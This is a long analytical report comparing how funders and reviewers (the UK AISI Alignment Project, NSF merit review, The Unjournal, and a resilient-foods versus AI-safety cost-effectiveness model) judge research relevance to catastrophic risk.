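A third project shows how hard it can be to judge relevance even within a narrow call. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour follows a known probability distribution, which might make it easier to predict what a model will learn. They will examine whether developers could use this to steer training towards safer models, and whether a related technical change makes training faster and improves performance. If only the technical change succeeds, the project could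 help developers build more capable systems without making them safer.

The companies in the coalition have a similar mixture of motives. OpenAI and Anthropic understand the systems being studied and would have to put many of the findings into practice. They also have a commercial interest in research that makes their products acceptable, and less interest in research suggesting that they should not build them. Publishing each funder's extra criteria would let outsiders check whether these interests affected which projects were funded.

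AISI pays grantees monthly in arrears, after they report on agreed milestones, and requires a final report. These rules are stricter than those of the private funders described earlier, but they cover whether the work is delivered, not whether it is relevant.

### Two criteria for every science

NSF receives more than 43,000 proposals a year and makes about 8,300 awards, according to R&D World's *NSF mandates immediate open access, disallows grant funds to pay for it*. It judged proposals on one criterion in 1951 and had eleven criteria by 1974. Since the 1990s it has used two, intellectual merit and broader impacts. Intellectual merit is a proposal's potential to advance knowledge. Broader impacts is its potential to benefit society and help achieve specific outcomes society wants.

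NSF reviewers consider the same five elements under each criterion, and most of these elements resemble the Alignment Project's criteria. Oklahoma State University's *Understanding NSF Merit Review* explains the five elements for applicants.

| What reviewers judge | Alignment Project | NSF |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Benefit | Relevance to AI alignment, and results that others can use | Advancing knowledge, and benefiting society |
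| Originality | New approaches that go beyond small improvements | Creative, original or potentially transformative ideas |
| Plan | Clear and realistic within the time and budget | Well reasoned, with a way to assess success |
| People | Expertise and track record | Qualifications |
| Resources | A reasonable, justified budget | Adequate resources at the institution or through partners |

The large difference is in the first row. "Benefiting society" is broad, and the examples in the University of Utah's *NSF Merit Review Criteria & funding priorities* include science education, public engagement, national security and economic competitiveness. A project to detect engineered viruses in sewage could earn credit for broader impacts because the method might give early warning of a pandemic, or because the team would train six students and put on a museum exhibition. A high rating does not show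 which of these impressed the reviewer, so nobody can use it to measure relevance to catastrophic risk.

NSF's own staff are less sure how to assess broader impacts than intellectual merit. In a survey by the National Science Board (2025), which sets NSF's policies, 96% thought it was clear how to assess intellectual merit, but only 53% thought so of broader impacts. Most (61%) said they gave more weight to intellectual merit, while 34% weighed the two equally and 5% gave more weight to broader impacts. Only a little over 200 people answered each question, but the gap between 96% and 53% is too large to be explained by sampling error.

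The Board recommended keeping both criteria, defining them better and renaming the second "Societal Benefits". ASTC, an association of science centres, wants reviewers to score the two separately. Programme staff could then see when they had chosen excellent science with little public benefit, or the reverse, which a single overall rating hides.

### From the panel's advice to a decision

NSF reviewers write individual assessments and rate each proposal on a scale from Excellent to Poor. Many then discuss the proposals as a panel. The reviewers advise a programme officer, an NSF employee who knows the field and recommends whether to fund the project. The officer can depart from the panel's ranking, for instance to avoid funding several similar studies. A division director must agree to the recommendation before the grants office makes the award.

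The officer gained more power in December 2025, after a 43-day government shutdown had left a backlog and NSF had lost many staff. NSF's memorandum *Updates to Merit Review Processes* (2025) lowered the minimum number of reviews from three to two and allowed an NSF employee to write one of them if outside reviewers could not be found. Officers could now recommend an award without panel discussion if the individual reviews supported it, and panelists could no longer request discussion of a proposal that the officer had set aside.

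These changes save time, but they make it easier for one person's view of relevance to decide the outcome. If three reviewers give scores of +3, +3 and −3, an officer can see that one disagrees with the other two. With only one +3 and the −3, the officer has to guess which is unusual. The memorandum also limited most panel summaries to five sentences and did not require panels to comment on each criterion, because the individual reviews already do so. By contrast, the National Science Board's *NSF Merit Review for a Changing Landscape* (2026) calls for a "full, documented, and transparent review of both criteria".

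NSF is also trying out ways to fund proposals that divide a panel. Stone (2026), in *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, announced "Golden Tickets", which let a single reviewer champion an exceptional proposal that might not win consensus. Like the S-process, this carries the risk that the champion is mistaken. NSF says it will still require every funded project to meet a standard of scientific rigour. This should screen out bad science, though harmful research may still meet the standard.

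A larger change would have taken some decisions away from scientists. In May 2026 the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) proposed giving political appointees the power to approve grants and letting agencies end active grants when their priorities change. Van Deelen (2026) reports in *NSF Will Not Change Grantmaking Rules to Align With OMB, for Now* that NSF had planned to bring its own rules into line but dropped the plan in November. Appointees answer to an elected government, which gives them a claim to judge what the public needs. But research on a rare catastrophe may outlast one government, and a team that could lose its grant when priorities change would have reason to choose a safer subject.

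### A private concern in a public call

NSF sometimes decides relevance in advance. In 2023 it offered about $20 million through its Safe Learning-Enabled Systems programme, with part of the money from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving). A learning-enabled system has a component trained on data, such as the part of a self-driving car that recognises pedestrians.

The call was for research on how such systems could stay safe in conditions their designers had not foreseen. Researchers could propose to inspect a model's internal workings for behaviour that ordinary testing would miss, or to monitor a system for strange behaviour once it was in use. Projects that would improve safety mainly by making a system better at its ordinary task were out of scope. Open Philanthropy later set a similar rule in its call for proposals. Under this rule, applicants with a project like the Stanford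 one would have had to base their case on steering models towards safety rather than on faster training.

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told other researchers that Open Philanthropy's support had been essential to creating the programme. If so, a private funder concerned about AI risk got a public agency to fund research on it by paying only part of the cost. NSF announced the first awards, worth $10.9 million, later in 2023.

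The donor helped decide the topic of the competition, and reviewers had no reason to reopen that question when the proposals arrived. But the donor could not direct money to its friends, because NSF published the call, anyone eligible could compete, and NSF's own reviewers and officers chose the projects. A donor therefore has most influence over relevance and least over quality. One could object to a donor steering public research in this way. The division seems sensible if the donor has noticed a real gap, but bad if the donor is wrong about the risk.

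### Deciding relevance before or after proposals arrive

Suppose a panel can fund either a very good study of how to detect engineered viruses or an excellent study of how a harmless virus copies itself. Reviewers who give more weight to intellectual merit will probably choose the second. If the call were limited to research on detecting pandemics, the second study would be ineligible, and reviewers would never compare the two.

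This is an advantage if the people who wrote the call were right about what the world needs. But the study of the harmless virus might reveal a mechanism that later makes vaccines much faster to produce, and reviewers for a targeted call would never consider it. General merit review allows for such discoveries because no single list determines everything NSF funds and different panels make different mistakes.

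Even under general review, NSF makes some decisions about relevance before proposals reach a panel, when it divides its budget among programmes in biology, computing, engineering and other fields. As at Coefficient Giving, proposals mostly compete within their own field, so no panellist is responsible for asking whether the whole agency spends too little on catastrophic risk. That question would be easier to ask if NSF built its collection of grants more deliberately, as the Board has called for.

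The panels also need people who understand the subject. FASEB's *Washington Update* reports that NSF has had trouble finding reviewers for small fields and fast-moving technologies, and plans to begin by revising its conflict-of-interest rules. Much research on catastrophic risk is in fields that are both small and fast-moving. An expert in a neighbouring field can check the statistics in a proposal on controlling AI agents but may not know whether companies have already tried the idea. The Alignment Project was able to assign specialists from the start, but they were more likely to know the applicants and to share AISI's view of what matters.

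In *NSF Leadership in a New Golden Age of Science*, Stone describes a future NSF that uses both designs. In some calls, researchers would follow their curiosity "without regard to practical application". In others, NSF would name an objective and let researchers choose the method. Mathematicians would no longer have to invent a connection to national security, and the agency could ask directly for work on a particular danger. NSF's choice of objectives would also matter much more.

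Some limits can apply to every call. NSF's draft guidance of June 2026 bars funding for research leading to "dangerous gain of function", which means giving an infectious agent or toxin new abilities that could cause serious harm. A fixed ban is easier to apply consistently than a panel's general sense of benefit, but it can miss dangerous work. R&D World notes that this one does not cover research done entirely on computers. Using AI to design a dangerous virus without making it would therefore fall outside the ban.

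### Do impact criteria reward promises?

When reviewers assess impact, they have only the applicant's predictions to go on. Bold predictions are easy to make, and few funders check years later whether they came true. Critics therefore argue that impact criteria select people who are good at making promises. Jennifer Chubb and Richard Watermeyer interviewed senior academics in Britain and Australia for an article published in 2017, and some admitted to exaggerating or inventing the future impact of their research in grant applications.

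Reviewers know that applicants exaggerate, but discounting every claim equally does not change how the applications rank. Suppose an honest applicant says that AI companies have a 6% chance of adopting a new safety method. A rival with a worse method, whose true chance is 3%, claims 18%. If reviewers divide both figures by three, they get 2% and 6%, and the rival still wins. They would need to know who had exaggerated more, which usually means investigating the claims or checking how the applicants' earlier promises turned out.

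Exaggeration is a worse problem for catastrophic risk, because nobody can check the promised benefit later and the possible size of a catastrophe can make even a tiny claimed reduction in risk look impressive. Applicants can also exaggerate intellectual merit by overstating how "transformative" their ideas are, but other scientists can at least see later whether anyone used them.

Defenders of impact criteria reply that taxpayers are entitled to know what they are paying for. In *Merit Review* (2025), a former chair of the National Science Board argues that it is no longer enough to say "trust us, good things will happen". Without an impact criterion, scientists would decide among themselves what deserves public money, and they might neglect dangers that fall between disciplines or that bring little prestige to those who study them.

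This is a good reason to require a public justification, but not to make every applicant write one. The government can explain why it wants research on the control of AI systems and then ask applicants only how their project would contribute. Applicants to the Alignment Project, for example, did not need to prove that misaligned AI was a serious danger. This gives applicants less to exaggerate, though it also encourages researchers to describe their existing work in the language of the call. UK Research and Innovation, Britain's main public research funder and a supporter of the Alignment Project, stopped requiring separate impact statements in 2020 and now expects applicants to address impact in the main case for their research.

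Funders could also discourage exaggeration by asking applicants for one or two near-term claims that someone can check, such as whether an AI company will test the method within two years, and showing reviewers the results when the applicant next seeks money. NSF already asks whether a proposal includes a way to assess success, and AISI collects a final report on every project. Comparing such reports with the original applications would show which researchers tend to promise more than they deliver.

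## The Unjournal: rating published research for relevance

The Unjournal pays experts to review research in economics, social science and policy that might inform important decisions. It publishes their reviews and ratings but does not accept or reject papers as a journal would. Many of the papers it reviews are working papers, which academics post online before any journal has reviewed them. Unlike grant reviewers, who can judge only what an applicant proposes to do, its reviewers can read the results.

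The Unjournal judges relevance twice, first when its team chooses papers and again when the experts it hires rate each one. According to its *What research to target?*, these experts spend many hours on a paper and know its narrow subject. The people who choose the papers spend less time and usually work in a neighbouring field. Their quicker judgement matters more in one respect, because papers the team rejects are never reviewed.

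### Choosing a paper

Whoever suggests a paper explains why it matters, lists the claims that need checking and rates it from 0 to 100. The Unjournal's *Suggesting research (forms, guidance)* treats this rating as a percentile, so a 70 means the paper is a better candidate for review than 70% of those in the database. A second team member then rates it without seeing the first rating. If the average is at least 65, the specialists in that field vote on a scale from "Strong Yes" to "Strong No". If they choose the paper, a manager commissions at least two reviews.

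A paper that its suggester rates 95 can go to a vote even if the second person rates it only 35. The vote guards against one person's enthusiasm, and The Unjournal's *Project submission, selection and prioritization* also requires more than one team member to support a paper.

The team rates the value of reviewing a paper rather than the value of the paper itself. It adapts the criteria of importance, neglectedness and tractability. Neglectedness means how badly journals serve that kind of research, and tractability includes whether The Unjournal can find experts with something useful to say about it. A very important paper can get a low rating if other experts have already reviewed it thoroughly in public.

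### Why a flawed paper may deserve review first

In *Prioritization ratings*, The Unjournal says it may give influential work high priority "regardless of its rigor and quality". This follows from the value of information.

Suppose a funder is about to spend $10 million because of a prominent paper, and there is a 30% chance that the paper contains an error that would make the spending useless. If a review would find such an error half the time, and the funder would then spend the money well, the review is worth 0.3 × 0.5 × $10 million = $1.5 million on average. Now suppose an unknown researcher has written a sound paper that could move another $10 million from a useless project to a good one, but no funder has read it. If a review raises the chance that a funder acts on this paper by 5 percentage points, it is worth $0.5 million, a third as much as reviewing the weaker but more prominent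 paper.

The order reverses if a review can raise the unknown paper's chance by more than 15 points. It also reverses if the first funder never sees the review or has already spent the money. The case for reviewing prominent work first therefore depends on whether the people relying on that work will read a review in time, and on how much attention a good review can bring to an unknown researcher.

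The Unjournal gives low priority to work that a famous researcher put together quickly for a conference or a consulting client, but it will usually review a paper by an unknown author if a major foundation already relies on it. When a paper is neither well known nor influential, the team examines its methods more closely, because a review can help such a paper only by showing that it deserves more attention.

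### AI scores for candidate papers

In March 2026, The Unjournal (2026) released a prototype that uses AI models to find and score papers. The prototype collects new research from sources such as the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and the models score each paper from 0 to 10 on five criteria. The weight of each criterion depends on whether the paper is prominent.

The table compares two invented papers that are equally relevant to decisions and equally recent. Each score is multiplied by its weight and by ten to put the totals on a scale of 100. This scaling is only illustrative.

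| Criterion | Prominent paper: score | Weight | Points | Less-known paper: score | Weight | Points |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Decision relevance | 8 | 40% | 32 | 8 | 30% | 24 |
| Timing | 9 | 25% | 22.5 | 9 | 15% | 13.5 |
| Real-world influence | 7 | 20% | 14 | 4 | 20% | 8 |
| Methodological potential | 5 | 10% | 5 | 8 | 25% | 20 |
| Prominence | 9 | 5% | 4.5 | 2 | 10% | 2 |
| Total | | | 78 | | | 67.5 |

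The tool recommends prioritising papers that score 75 or more and monitoring those that score between 50 and 74, so only the prominent paper goes forward. The less-known paper earns 15 more points for its better methods but 17 fewer for relevance and timing, although the two papers have identical scores on both. Even a perfect 10 for methods would raise the less-known paper's total only to 72.5.

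The Unjournal gives methods more weight in the second formula so that its reviews can help rigorous work that others have overlooked. In this example, however, the formula lowers the less-known paper's score, which would have been 71.5 with the weights for prominent work. This is partly because the second formula doubles the weight of prominence, even though the papers it covers have little prominence by definition.

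The scoring instructions favour well-known sources too. Every NBER paper must get at least 8 for prominence. If a prominent paper is relevant to decisions, the model should give it at least 7 for methods and let the reviewers judge its quality. Following that instruction would raise the prominent paper in the table from 78 to 80.

The Unjournal calibrated the scores against 353 decisions its team had already made, and it adjusts them for particular fields. This helps the tool imitate the team, but if the team has undervalued some kind of research on catastrophic risk, a tool that matches its decisions perfectly will undervalue it too. A better test of the tool would be whether papers with high scores led to reviews that found serious errors or that somebody used.

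Later versions address some of these problems. The Unjournal now shows one score for the value of reviewing a paper and another for the relevance and rigour of the research itself, so that readers don't mistake a high priority for praise. Users can change the weights, the default score includes human ratings where they exist, and people still make the final choice. The developers have also run targeted searches for papers on catastrophic risk with large data sets. They began testing whether small changes to the instructions would change the scores after a commenter raised the question.

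### Nine ratings for each paper

Once the team has chosen a paper, reviewers, whom The Unjournal calls evaluators, write a report much like a journal review. They also give the nine ratings set out in The Unjournal's *Guidelines for evaluators*.

| Rating | What the reviewer judges | Scale |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Overall assessment | Quality, credibility and importance together | 0–100% |
| Claims and evidence | Whether strong evidence supports clearly stated claims | 0–100% |
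| Methods | Whether the methods are suitable and the results robust | 0–100% |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | What the paper adds, especially for important problems | 0–100% |
| Logic and communication | Whether the reasoning is clear and open | 0–100% |
| Open, replicable science | Whether others could repeat and build on the work | 0–100% |
| Relevance and usefulness | Whether the work could help with global priorities, and whether practitioners could use it | 0–100% |
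| Deserved journal tier | Where the paper should appear | 0–5 |
| Predicted journal tier | Where it will appear | 0–5 |

Reviewers give a best estimate and a 90% credible interval for each rating. If a reviewer rates a paper's relevance at 70% with an interval from 50% to 85%, the reviewer is 90% sure that someone with complete evidence and good judgement would choose a rating in that range. Funders can then give more weight to confident ratings. The authors have two weeks to respond before The Unjournal publishes everything.

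The Unjournal once suggested how much each rating should count towards the overall assessment. *Why these guidelines/metrics?* explains that the organisation dropped these weights because they were ad hoc and added clutter to a crowded form. Some people had also taken them to mean that relevance to global priorities was unimportant.

The percentages compare a paper with serious research in the same area that the reviewer has come across in the last three years. This works better for methods than for relevance, since an economist can say whether a paper uses better statistics than similar papers, but some areas matter more to catastrophic risk than others. An average paper on engineered pandemics would get 50%, while an unusually practical paper on school attendance might get 90%, even though someone trying to prevent a catastrophe would probably learn more from the pandemic paper. Funders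 most often need to compare papers from different fields, and they shouldn't use these percentages to do that.

### Two questions become one

Until about October 2024, reviewers gave each paper two relevance ratings. "Real-world relevance" covered whether its assumptions were realistic, whether policymakers could understand it, and whether it included practical figures such as cost-effectiveness estimates. "Relevance to global priorities" covered whether its topic and approach could help people choose between important problems or find effective ways to tackle them.

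The current form combines these into one rating. The first criterion is whether the topic and approach are "likely to be useful to global priorities, cause prioritization, and high-impact interventions". The older questions about realism, useful estimates and clear communication follow.

There is some evidence for combining the two relevance ratings. Reinstein, who directs The Unjournal, used an AI coding assistant to analyse 95 reviews of 49 papers in *Unjournal data update* (2025). Within individual reviewers, the two relevance ratings had the highest correlation of any pair of quality ratings, at 0.69. Some reviewers tend to rate a paper high or low on everything, which accounts for 57% of the variation. The next strongest pattern, which accounts for about 20%, separates both relevance ratings from those for methods and open science. Reviewers apparently treated the two kinds of relevance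 as similar to each other and distinct from quality.

They did not treat the two ratings as identical, since a correlation of 0.69 means that one accounts for a little under half of the variation in the other. The Unjournal kept the rating for advancing knowledge separate, even though its correlation with relevance to global priorities was almost the same (0.68).

For some papers the difference matters. Suppose one paper asks how to contain an engineered pandemic but assumes that every government will share its data at once. A reviewer might have given it 90% for its topic and 30% for realism. A realistic and readable study of parking fines might have got 30% for its topic and 90% for realism. On the new form, both could get 60%. A funder would want someone to redo the first paper with better assumptions and could safely ignore the second, but can't tell them apart from the combined score.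 The written reviews may explain the difference, but that doesn't help someone sorting hundreds of papers by score. The Unjournal could keep the shorter form and ask reviewers for both numbers only when they differ by more than, say, 20 points.

### How far reviewers agree about relevance

If two experts rate the same paper's relevance very differently, a funder can't put much trust in either rating. Reinstein measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 when reviewers agree perfectly and 0 when they agree no more than expected by chance. Researchers often want an alpha of at least 0.667 before they use ratings for serious decisions. The table also gives a version of alpha based only on the order of the ratings, and how often one reviewer's best estimate fell inside another's 90% interval.

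| Rating | Alpha | Alpha, order only | Estimates inside the other reviewer's interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Methods | 0.54 | 0.40 | 56% |
| Overall assessment | 0.52 | 0.38 | 65% |
| Real-world relevance | 0.40 | 0.23 | 55% |
| Relevance to global priorities | 0.34 | 0.15 | 54% |
| Logic and communication | 0.31 | 0.17 | 53% |
| Advancing knowledge and practice | 0.19 | 0.20 | 51% |
| Open, replicable science | 0.03 | −0.03 | 39% |

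Reviewers agreed less about a paper's relevance to global priorities than about its methods or realism. *Just Ask the Model* (Klotzbücher, Reinstein and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap in a later set of The Unjournal's reviews, where the rank correlation between pairs of reviewers was 0.43 for the overall assessment and 0.13 for relevance. With about 37 pairs, the true correlation for relevance could plausibly be anywhere from −0.2 to 0.4.

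The reviewers' credible intervals were also too narrow to account for their disagreement. If two reviewers' intervals were accurate and their errors independent, each interval should contain the other reviewer's best estimate about three-quarters of the time. For relevance ratings, it did so 54% of the time. Either the reviewers were overconfident or they understood the question differently.

One innocent explanation for weak agreement between reviewers is that The Unjournal reviews only papers its team considers relevant. Suppose that true relevance across all papers has a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 20 points, and that each reviewer's errors have a standard deviation of 10. Two reviewers' ratings would then have a correlation of 0.8. If the team picks papers so similar in relevance that the true standard deviation is only 5 points, the correlation falls to 0.2, even though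 the reviewers are as accurate as before. The Unjournal could find out how much this matters by asking reviewers to rate a few papers that its team had rejected.

Selection could fully explain why reviewers agree more about methods than relevance only if the chosen papers differ more in their methods than in their relevance. That is possible, since the team accepts prominent work regardless of its rigour. But reviewers are also hired for their knowledge of a field, and an expert on climate economics can spot a bad statistical model without knowing which decisions a foundation will face next year. Reviewers may also disagree about how much future generations count, and expertise in economics would not settle that disagreement.

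The Unjournal typically has two reviewers per paper, and adding more would make the average rating more reliable. A standard formula for averaging ratings suggests that if agreement between two reviewers is 0.34, the average of about four would reach the usual standard of 0.667. If agreement is 0.13, it would take about fourteen.

Klotzbücher and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-5 Pro, since superseded, the same instructions as the human reviewers. Its relevance ratings had a rank correlation of 0.43 with the average human rating, compared with 0.13 between two humans. This comparison favours the model, because an average of two people's ratings contains less random error than one person's rating. When the researchers corrected for this in the overall assessment ratings, the model's correlation fell from 0.52 to 0.44, almost the same as the correlation between two humans. The model also rated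 relevance about six points higher than people did. It may be a useful extra reviewer, but its agreement with people doesn't show that its ratings are right, and it could be judging relevance by how important a topic sounds, as people tend to.

Reinstein's data contain very little about catastrophic risk. Reviewers gave papers in this area and in forecasting an average overall rating of 67%, compared with 79% for global health in poorer countries, but the 67% average comes from only nine ratings. Agreement between reviewers (alpha) on the overall assessment was 0.22 across four papers, which is too few to show whether experts disagree more about catastrophic risk than about other subjects.

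### Research that rarely gets a review

Under the prototype's instructions, a purely conceptual paper gets 1 or 2 out of 10 for methods, and papers on AI governance must be "genuinely quantitative". A little-known essay on how governments could keep control of advanced AI might score 9 for decision relevance, 9 for timing, 5 for influence, 1 for methods and 3 for prominence, which would give it a total of 56 points. A methods score of 9 would raise the total to 76, above the threshold.

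Much work on catastrophic risk is conceptual because there is little data to analyse. When Reinstein went through the research agenda of the Global Priorities Institute, an Oxford research centre, The Unjournal listed the value of humanity's future and questions in decision theory among the topics less relevant to it. The Unjournal also says technical AI safety is less likely to fall within its scope.

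As a small organisation, The Unjournal has good reasons to specialise. Its team knows economics and social science, and a reviewer can check a regression more reliably than an argument about what a superintelligent system would want. Other venues, such as the Alignment Journal, review technical safety research. A funder needs to remember that a paper may lack a review because of The Unjournal's choice of subjects, rather than a low opinion of the paper.

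Prominence is harder to defend as a filter for catastrophic risk. Researchers on a neglected danger will usually have few citations and no famous co-authors, because few people work on it. The Unjournal also wants to build its reputation among academics, and admits that focusing on subjects they consider niche, such as the game theory of AI safety, could lower its status. Two of its funders, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Long-Term Future Fund, give most of their money to such subjects. The Unjournal could reserve a few reviews each year for little-known papers on catastrophic risk and see whether those reviews are less useful than its others.

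Reviewing AI research has also been difficult because the field moves so fast that a review taking months may arrive too late. In its *AI Safety & Governance Evaluation* (2026), The Unjournal said it had no clear strategy for the subject after following it for more than a year. One candidate for review was an October 2025 essay in which the philosopher Toby Ord argued that reinforcement learning, a way of training AI by rewarding good answers, was reaching its limits. He had inferred this from company charts with missing numbers on their axes. The essay fitted the organisation's criteria because it was prominent, quantitative and open to dispute. Six months later, nobody had independently checked the whole calculation, but newer studies had changed the evidence, and the team was asking whether a review was still worthwhile.

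The Unjournal has reviewed some work on catastrophic risk. It began with a paper comparing resilient foods with AI safety, and has since reviewed a survey of experts on AI safety practices and a paper on economic growth and existential risk.

### Starting from a decision

In 2024, The Unjournal began testing a different approach called Pivotal Questions. It asks funders and research groups which questions affect their choices, rather than looking for papers that might matter to somebody. It then selects about two to five papers on each question. Reviewers assess what these papers imply for the answer, and a manager combines their conclusions in a report for the organisation that raised the question.

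This approach addresses the main weakness of a general relevance rating, because the reviewer knows who will use the research and what for. It also requires a question that evidence could answer. The Unjournal rated sample questions on this criterion out of 10. Whether creatine, a dietary supplement, raises vegetarians' IQ got 8, and the effect of economic growth on existential risk got 6. Whether AI could lead to very bad outcomes got 3, because "could" and "very bad" are vague.

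A more precise version of the question was how likely it is that at least 10% of humanity will die within some five-year period before 2100, and how this likelihood depends on investment in computing power for AI. This version is clearer but no easier to answer, because making a question precise doesn't produce data about it. A project that prefers answerable questions will therefore tend to choose those with more ordinary evidence.

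According to The Unjournal's *Is Cultured Meat Commercially Viable?*, the team sketched 19 questions for its pilot and chose four. None of the four is about catastrophic risk. Two, from the charity adviser Founders Pledge, concern measures of wellbeing. Animal Charity Evaluators asked how far plant-based products replace animal products, and The Unjournal proposed a question about the cost of growing meat from cells.

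The question about meat shows how the team narrows a problem. A funder ultimately wants to know how much animal suffering another dollar for cultured meat would prevent. That depends on consumers, laws and many other things, so The Unjournal focused on one factor, the average cost of producing a kilogram of cultured chicken in 2031, 2036 and 2051. If the cost is almost certain to stay too high, or to fall without more funding, then more funding will achieve little.

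The cultured meat project also shows why influential work needs checking. In a 2020 study commissioned by Open Philanthropy, David Humbird concluded that cultured meat was very unlikely to become as cheap as ordinary meat, and the team saw signs that the study had affected funding. In a 2024 paper, Pasitka and colleagues described a process that might produce cultured chicken for $6.20 a pound, about the price of organic chicken. Funders who rely on whichever study is wrong could misdirect a lot of money. But the project had no partner organisation when the team described it, so no funder had committed to using the answer.

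### Have the reviews changed anything?

The Unjournal's theory of change is that rigorous reviews correct errors, correcting errors improves funding decisions, and better decisions save lives or reduce suffering. Most of the evidence concerns whether reviews correct errors.

The Unjournal's *Do authors update their papers after Unjournal evaluations?* (2026) covers 57 cases. Authors formally replied in 16. Staff found clear evidence of substantial revision in five cases and a stated intention to revise in seven more, but had not yet assessed 35. If the assessed cases are typical, a little under a quarter of papers change substantially in response to a review. They may not be typical, because staff could have noticed the revised papers first.

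An automated comparison of earlier and later versions of 20 papers found that six had changed by more than 50 lines. The Unjournal's *Evidence* warns that this doesn't show the reviews caused the changes, since authors also respond to journal referees and seminar audiences. One of the six, on celebrities who promoted vaccination in Indonesia, lost more than a third of its text, as often happens when authors shorten a working paper for a journal. The Unjournal's staff have also asked language models to match changes to particular comments. For a paper on the economic effects of climate change, one model found several unusually close matches, according to The Unjournal's list of examples. Such matches are more convincing than a count of altered lines, but a model asked whether reviews changed a paper may be too quick to say they did.

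The Unjournal could get better evidence of its reviews' effects from its own selection process. Papers with an average rating just below 65 don't normally go to a vote, while otherwise similar papers just above it do. If the papers just above 65 later changed more, or more funders cited them, the reviews would be the most likely reason.

There is even less evidence about decisions. The fullest account is The Unjournal's *Post-Workshop Survey Results* (2026), which covers an online workshop in March 2026 on the two wellbeing questions. Nine of about 27 participants answered the survey. One of them, Peter Hickman, had previously treated a year of healthy life as worth 10 "WELLBYs", but after the workshop he considered 4 to 7 a better starting point. One WELLBY is a one-point rise in one person's life satisfaction, on a scale of 0 to 10, for a year. Hickman's change would raise the value of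 a mental health programme that produced 100 WELLBYs from 10 years of healthy life to between 14 and 25, which could easily change its rank among a funder's options.

Hickman nevertheless gave the workshop the lowest rating of anyone, and didn't think the subject was a current priority for Coefficient Giving. The Happier Lives Institute, a research group, made the clearest change of plan when it decided to work on how to weight different aspects of wellbeing. Nobody in the survey reported a change to a grant. One participant complained that the discussion had concentrated on problems academics already study and neglected those most likely to affect funding decisions.

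The organisers tried to record participants' beliefs, which is the right way to find out whether evidence changes minds. The session for this was the least popular, with an average rating of 1 out of 3, and participants called it rushed, long and hard to follow. It would be simpler to ask each funder before a review what it plans to spend and which finding would change that plan, and then ask again a year later.

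## Resilient foods against AI safety: estimating risk reduced per dollar

A few researchers go beyond ratings and try to calculate how much a sum of money would reduce the risk of catastrophe. In *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*, Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues (2022) compared research on resilient foods with research on AI safety, and concluded that the next dollar would almost certainly do more good if it went to resilient foods.

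A full-scale nuclear war could put enough smoke into the atmosphere to block much of the sunlight for five to ten years, and the world stores only about half a year's food. Resilient foods are those people could still produce, such as mushrooms, seaweed, or protein from bacteria that feed on natural gas. Research and planning beforehand would help countries increase production before their stores ran out. ALLFED, a past applicant to the S-process, coordinates this work, and three of the paper's four authors had ties to it.

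### How the model works

The model has one part for food and one for AI. The food part multiplies the chance of a disaster by the damage to humanity's long-term potential and by the share of that damage that resilient foods would prevent, then divides by the cost. Most inputs are ranges, and the software drew 32,000 combinations from them.

The researchers built two versions. One takes several inputs from a survey, and co-author Anders Sandberg chose the inputs for the other. Multiplying the average inputs for nuclear war gives a rough idea of the full calculation.

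| Average input | Survey version | Sandberg's version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Yearly chance of full-scale nuclear war between the US and Russia | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Years for which the preparation stays useful | 20 | 75 |
| Share of humanity's long-term potential lost in such a war | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss that resilient foods would prevent | 30% | 20% |
| Benefit lost because a backup food supply encourages larger arsenals | 4% | 0.4% |
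| Cost of the preparation | $80 million | $40 million |
| **Long-term potential saved** | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| **Saved per $1 million** | 0.018% | 0.013% |

Sandberg expected a nuclear war to do only a sixth as much lasting damage, but he expected the preparation to cost half as much and stay useful almost four times as long, so the results are close.

The two versions differ even more about smaller disasters that suddenly cut the world's food production by about 10%, such as a nuclear war between India and Pakistan. The estimated average loss of long-term potential was 13% in the survey and 0.03% in Sandberg's version. Although the total value is similar in both versions, preparing for these disasters is about as valuable as preparing for full-scale nuclear war in the survey version, but only about a hundredth as valuable in Sandberg's.

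The AI calculation adapts earlier work by Owen Cotton-Barratt and others. Its mean estimate for the loss of humanity's potential from AI is about 5%. It assumes that there will be about 500 safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrive, and that doubling their work would prevent 3% of the bad outcomes. One extra researcher would then remove about 0.02% of the AI risk, including the effect of other people who join the field as a result. At $6 million per career, that saves about 0.00017% of humanity's potential per $1 million, roughly a hundredth of the figures for food.

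### The results and what drives them

The full simulation compared AI safety with three different dollars spent on food.

| Dollar spent on resilient foods | Survey: times as good as AI safety | Survey: confidence that food is better | Sandberg: times as good | Sandberg: confidence |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| The next dollar | 400 | 98% | 100 | 99% |
| The average dollar of the programme | 20 | 92% | 10 | 97% |
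| The 100 millionth dollar | 6 | 84% | 4 | 93% |

The ratios for the average dollar are smaller than the rough calculation suggests, presumably because in some of the 32,000 combinations the AI safety field is tiny and one more researcher looks extremely valuable. Each confidence figure is the share of combinations in which food did better. Denkenberger and colleagues consider these figures more robust than the ratios.

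The gap between 400 and 6 comes almost entirely from the assumption that returns are logarithmic, which makes the value of another dollar inversely proportional to the amount already spent. ALLFED and others had spent less than $1 million on preparing resilient foods for a catastrophe, so the next dollar is worth about 100 times as much as one added to $100 million of existing spending.

The survey inputs are weak. ALLFED sent its questions to 32 researchers who study global catastrophic risk and got eight replies. Four came from people affiliated with ALLFED, including two of the paper's authors. ALLFED also asked what percentage of the damage resilient foods would prevent, which assumes they would prevent some. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these biases probably favour resilient foods.

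The probability of nuclear war is better supported, although experts disagree widely about such figures. The survey version counts only wars that start by mistake. It uses an earlier analysis of false alarms and lowers the result to account for 47 years without such a war. Mowshowitz, who had examined ALLFED's case in the S-process, helped with this correction.

To test the results, the researchers moved the inputs for food to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety came out ahead of the next dollar for food. This took three inputs in the survey version and five in Sandberg's, and they called the conclusion robust. But they left the inputs for AI safety unchanged. At the ends of the paper's own ranges most favourable to AI safety, AI threatens 20% of humanity's potential instead of 5%, and doubling safety work prevents 10% of the bad outcomes instead of 3%. Together, these two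 changes make AI safety about 12 times as valuable, which is enough to reverse the result for the 100 millionth dollar in both versions, but not for the next dollar.

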